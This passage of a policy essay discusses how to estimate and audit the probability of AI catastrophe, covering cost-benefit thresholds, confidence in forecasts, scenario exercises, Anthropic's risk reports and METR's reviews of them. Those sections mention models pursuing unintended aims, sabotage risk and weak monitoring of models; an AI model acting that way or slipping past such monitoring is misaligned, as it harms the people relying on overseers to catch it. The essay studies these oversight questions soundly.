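
American regulators commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million. At that rate, eight billion deaths would cost $80,000 trillion, and the third measure would be worth taking at any risk above about 0.013%. Even the superforecasters' figure is well above that. Some people also count everyone who might ever be born, which makes the loss so large that almost any probability justifies almost any measure. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. This reasoning doesn't require a forecast, since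 0.38% and 3% lead to the same answer.

The share of the risk that a measure would remove, r, matters as much as the probability p, and it can be negative. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restricting AI development would increase the risk, restrictions are not justified at any value of p, and they do more harm the higher p is. Two people who agree that p is 3% can therefore disagree about what to do, so someone who cites a probability of extinction to argue for a measure also has to show how much the measure would reduce it.

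Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help on balance even if the risk is negligible. The other benefits of such a policy cover its cost, so its threshold is 0% and nobody has to agree on p. This is sound advice for choosing what to do first. But the reader who challenged their conclusion asked whether policies should also help if the risk is high. At a risk of 3%, the third measure in the table saves $3 trillion on average and costs $1 trillion. A government that adopted only policies with a 0% threshold would give up that $2 trillion gain, and it would have to estimate p to know whether the gain was real.

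### Equal probabilities, unequal evidence

Two estimates of 50% can rest on very different amounts of evidence, as with the fair coin and the coin biased in an unknown direction. In their work on intelligence analysis, Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser distinguish a probability from confidence in that probability, and think decision-makers should hear both. Analysts often conflate the two. In 2017, for example, the CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win the 2016 election, while the National Security Agency (NSA) had "moderate confidence". Readers couldn't tell whether the NSA thought the claim was less likely or only less well supported.

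Friedman and Zeckhauser divide confidence in an estimate into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people differ, and how much the estimate could change with new information. Narayanan and Kapoor think that the evidence for AI extinction forecasts is poor and that reasonable people differ widely about them.

Anyone following the formula strictly would use only the probability, since a well-supported 3% and a poorly supported 3% give the same average saving. The strength of the support matters when the decision-maker could wait and learn more. For example, two estimates of 0.8% for the third measure would both fall below its 1% threshold, so neither would justify acting today.

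If no further research would change the first estimate, the government should drop the measure. For the second estimate, suppose a study has a 20% chance of raising the probability to 4% and an 80% chance of lowering it to zero, which average to 0.8%. At 4%, the measure would save $4 trillion on average and cost $1 trillion, a gain of $3 trillion. The study gives the government a 20% chance of that gain, so it is worth up to $600 billion. This assumes that such a study exists and would finish before the danger arrives. The best crux in the 2023 adversarial collaboration was expected to move Blake and Yael only about one point closer, which suggests that studies this informative are hard to design.

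The range of opinion also matters because a government has to explain its decisions to the public. A private investor can average conflicting estimates and act on the result, but a government also has to answer to citizens who accept only one of them. The wider the range, the more people will find the average unconvincing.

### Separating the storytellers from the underwriters

Writing a vivid story about an AI disaster can make the disaster seem more likely to the writer. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group write the stories and another decide how probable they are. The proposal is modelled on an exercise that the US government runs for insurers under its terrorism insurance program. In one round, insurers had to imagine a car bomb containing radioactive caesium at a named street corner in Atlanta. The scenario specified the time, the amount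 of explosive, the wind direction and the neighbourhoods the dust would reach, and the insurers estimated what they would have to pay.

For AI, the proposed process would run as follows.

1. An agency writes a detailed account of one catastrophe. In an example from the paper, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent and spreads it in twenty New York subway cars.
2. Experienced underwriters estimate how likely the event is over a given period, and how much damage it would do.
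3. Meanwhile they also update their estimates for disasters that have really happened.
4. The agency combines the figures into an overall estimate of the risk.
5. It publishes the story and the estimates, and starts again with a new story.

Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has thought of. Each round moves one catastrophe from the third group to the second. Suppose the underwriters give the subway attack a 1 in 500 chance per year and put the damage at $100 billion, an average loss of $200 million a year. An analyst who never wrote stories might have had a 25% chance of thinking of the attack anyway, and so would count only $50 million of that loss on average.

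This would improve on a bare P(doom), because outsiders could see which event each probability refers to and argue about it. Not letting the writers set the probabilities also removes one obvious source of exaggeration. But the Atlanta exercise asked insurers only about losses, and probabilities are harder to estimate. Underwriters know what it costs to clean up a city block, but they have no record of estimating how often terrorists will get help from AI.

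Carpenter and colleagues admit that without a catastrophe there is "no reality check" on the estimates. To allow for this, they add random errors to the underwriters' estimates of losses and assume that the errors average to zero. But if all the underwriters are ten times too optimistic, further rounds will repeat the mistake. Carpenter and colleagues also warn that people who have worked through many scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate the dangers they haven't imagined.

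### One company's claim under review

AI companies have begun to publish arguments about the risk from their own models, and outsiders have begun to review them. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. In August 2026 the company published a report covering February to July. According to ai.rud.is' blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

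Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument into numbered claims, which helps critics challenge a specific one. But it expresses their likelihood in words. It rates severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour and that the company hasn't noticed as "very unlikely", and safeguards as "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from it.

People use such words differently. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for anything up to 10%, while US intelligence analysts use it for 5% to 20%. If one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean a 1% chance of such misalignment, and "somewhat likely" to mean a 70% chance that safeguards are effective, the chance of misalignment without effective safeguards is 0.01 × 0.3, or 0.3%. A reader who takes the phrases to mean 10% and 55% gets 0.1 × 0.45, or 4.5%, 15 times higher. Unless a company ties its words to numbers,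 both readers can agree with every claim and still disagree about the combined probability.

METR, which catalogues AI agents' misbehaviour, reviewed this part of Anthropic's report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, though METR made small changes to the wording and method after hearing the company's comments.

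Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and its efforts to train good behaviour. Because the estimate depends on the models being weak, it becomes less reliable with every stronger model. An estimate based on proven safeguards might last longer.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. If the company would probably have written "low" even if the risk were higher, its writing "low" is weak evidence that the risk is low. The internal version included examples that the public one left out, and these made the reviewers think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than an outsider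 would conclude from the public version.

METR (2026) had already made a similar criticism in May, when it found that the company's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research and development was very low.

Reviewers can see more if a company lets them, but may then be able to tell the public less. Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, a conclusion Anthropic's own report had not reached.

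A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it was protecting secrets that could help competitors. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, and it added a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. The November reviewers saw much more than the October reviewers, who saw little but could publish their whole review. On the most important points, however, the November reviewers had to ask readers to trust them.

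Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk about auditing companies' safety claims because the claims are too general to prove or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR, wants investigators to produce evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Readers would still have to trust that evaluators weren't lying, but they could interpret the evidence themselves and tell which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly to the companies. Companies could also copy one another's safety methods, which is hard now because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially awkward.

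### Do official rules ask for a number?

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each large-scale risk from their most advanced models. They may express the estimate as a number, a point on a scale or a word such as "moderate", so a company can comply without publishing a percentage.

Company frameworks mostly set thresholds for what a model can do. Anthropic, for example, has thresholds for automating AI research and for helping to develop new biological and chemical weapons, and it must take further precautions when a model reaches one. OpenAI has written that it estimates the probability and severity of harm from loss of control, but this describes a practice it can change.

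The rules from the third source are still unwritten. Six AI companies signed an accord with the White House in September 2026 under which they are to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so it is too early to say whether the auditors will ask for a probability.

Requiring companies to give a number would be somewhat useful, since outsiders could compare companies and check each number against the company's own claims. But companies would have an incentive to give low numbers, and events would rarely show that they were too low. If a company said 0.01% and the true risk was 1%, there would still be a 99% chance of no catastrophe. Requiring the steps behind the estimate would be more useful, because outsiders could examine those immediately.

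### What an outsider can audit

How much justification an auditor should demand for an estimate depends on how probable the catastrophe must be for the measure to be worth taking. If that threshold is 0.1%, and nearly every published estimate is higher, the details of any one estimate hardly matter. If it is 1%, the decision depends on whether the government uses the experts' figure or the superforecasters', and it should be able to show why it preferred one.

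The wording of the event is the easiest thing to check. The LEAP question is specific enough, because it describes over 10% of humanity dying within five years, directly because of AI, by 2100. Irving's 50% has no date, and a "low" risk of catastrophic harm has neither a numerical probability nor a period. An estimate meant for policy should also state which precautions it assumes, since a 1% risk that assumes a safety law is in force is no argument against passing that law.

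METR's table of what it could and couldn't discuss is a good model for disclosing evidence. A forecaster who can't publish a piece of evidence can at least say that it exists, what kind it is, and whether the estimate depends on it. Readers who know what is missing can then discount the estimate.

Publishing the reasoning behind an estimate lets critics examine it. The Forecasting Research Institute published its tournament participants' explanations, and only because of that could Narayanan and Kapoor object that the participants were speculating. They praise the institute for publishing the explanations, and they want policymakers to ignore surveys that report only an average. Readers can also inspect Carlsmith's six premises. Anyone who thinks premise 5 deserves 10% instead of 40% can substitute that figure, which lowers the overall estimate from 5% to about 1.3%.

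Forecasters can also say in advance what would change their minds, as the participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration did. If a forecaster's estimate then moves much further than she said it would, an auditor can ask why, and she has to answer. She may have a good reason, such as a second piece of news.

Checking this requires a dated log of every revision and the reason for it. METR (2026) did something similar in March, when Anthropic revised a report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models. METR reviewed both versions, published both reviews and described the differences between them. Carlsmith's log is less complete, because he raised his total from 5% to more than 10% without publishing new figures for the premises.

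A log can also reveal that a forecaster overreacts to news, even if the outcome is never known. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin worked out how much a forecast should move. A forecaster who updates properly expects her next revision to be zero on average, since she would already have made any change she expected. So if she starts at p, the squares of her later changes should add up, on average, to p(1 − p) by the time the answer is known, and to no more than that before then.

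Suppose a forecaster starts at 1%. If she updates properly, the squares of her changes should add up to at most 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099, on average. Over the next few years, her estimate switches between 1% and 10% ten times. Each switch adds 0.09², or 0.0081, so the total is 0.081, about eight times that average. A forecaster who updated properly would move that much at most one time in eight. More switches would be stronger evidence that she was updating badly, and this evidence would be available before 2100.

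A forecaster who publishes 3% every year will always pass this test. An auditor can catch her only by comparing the log with the conditions she stated, to see whether anything that was supposed to change her mind has already happened.
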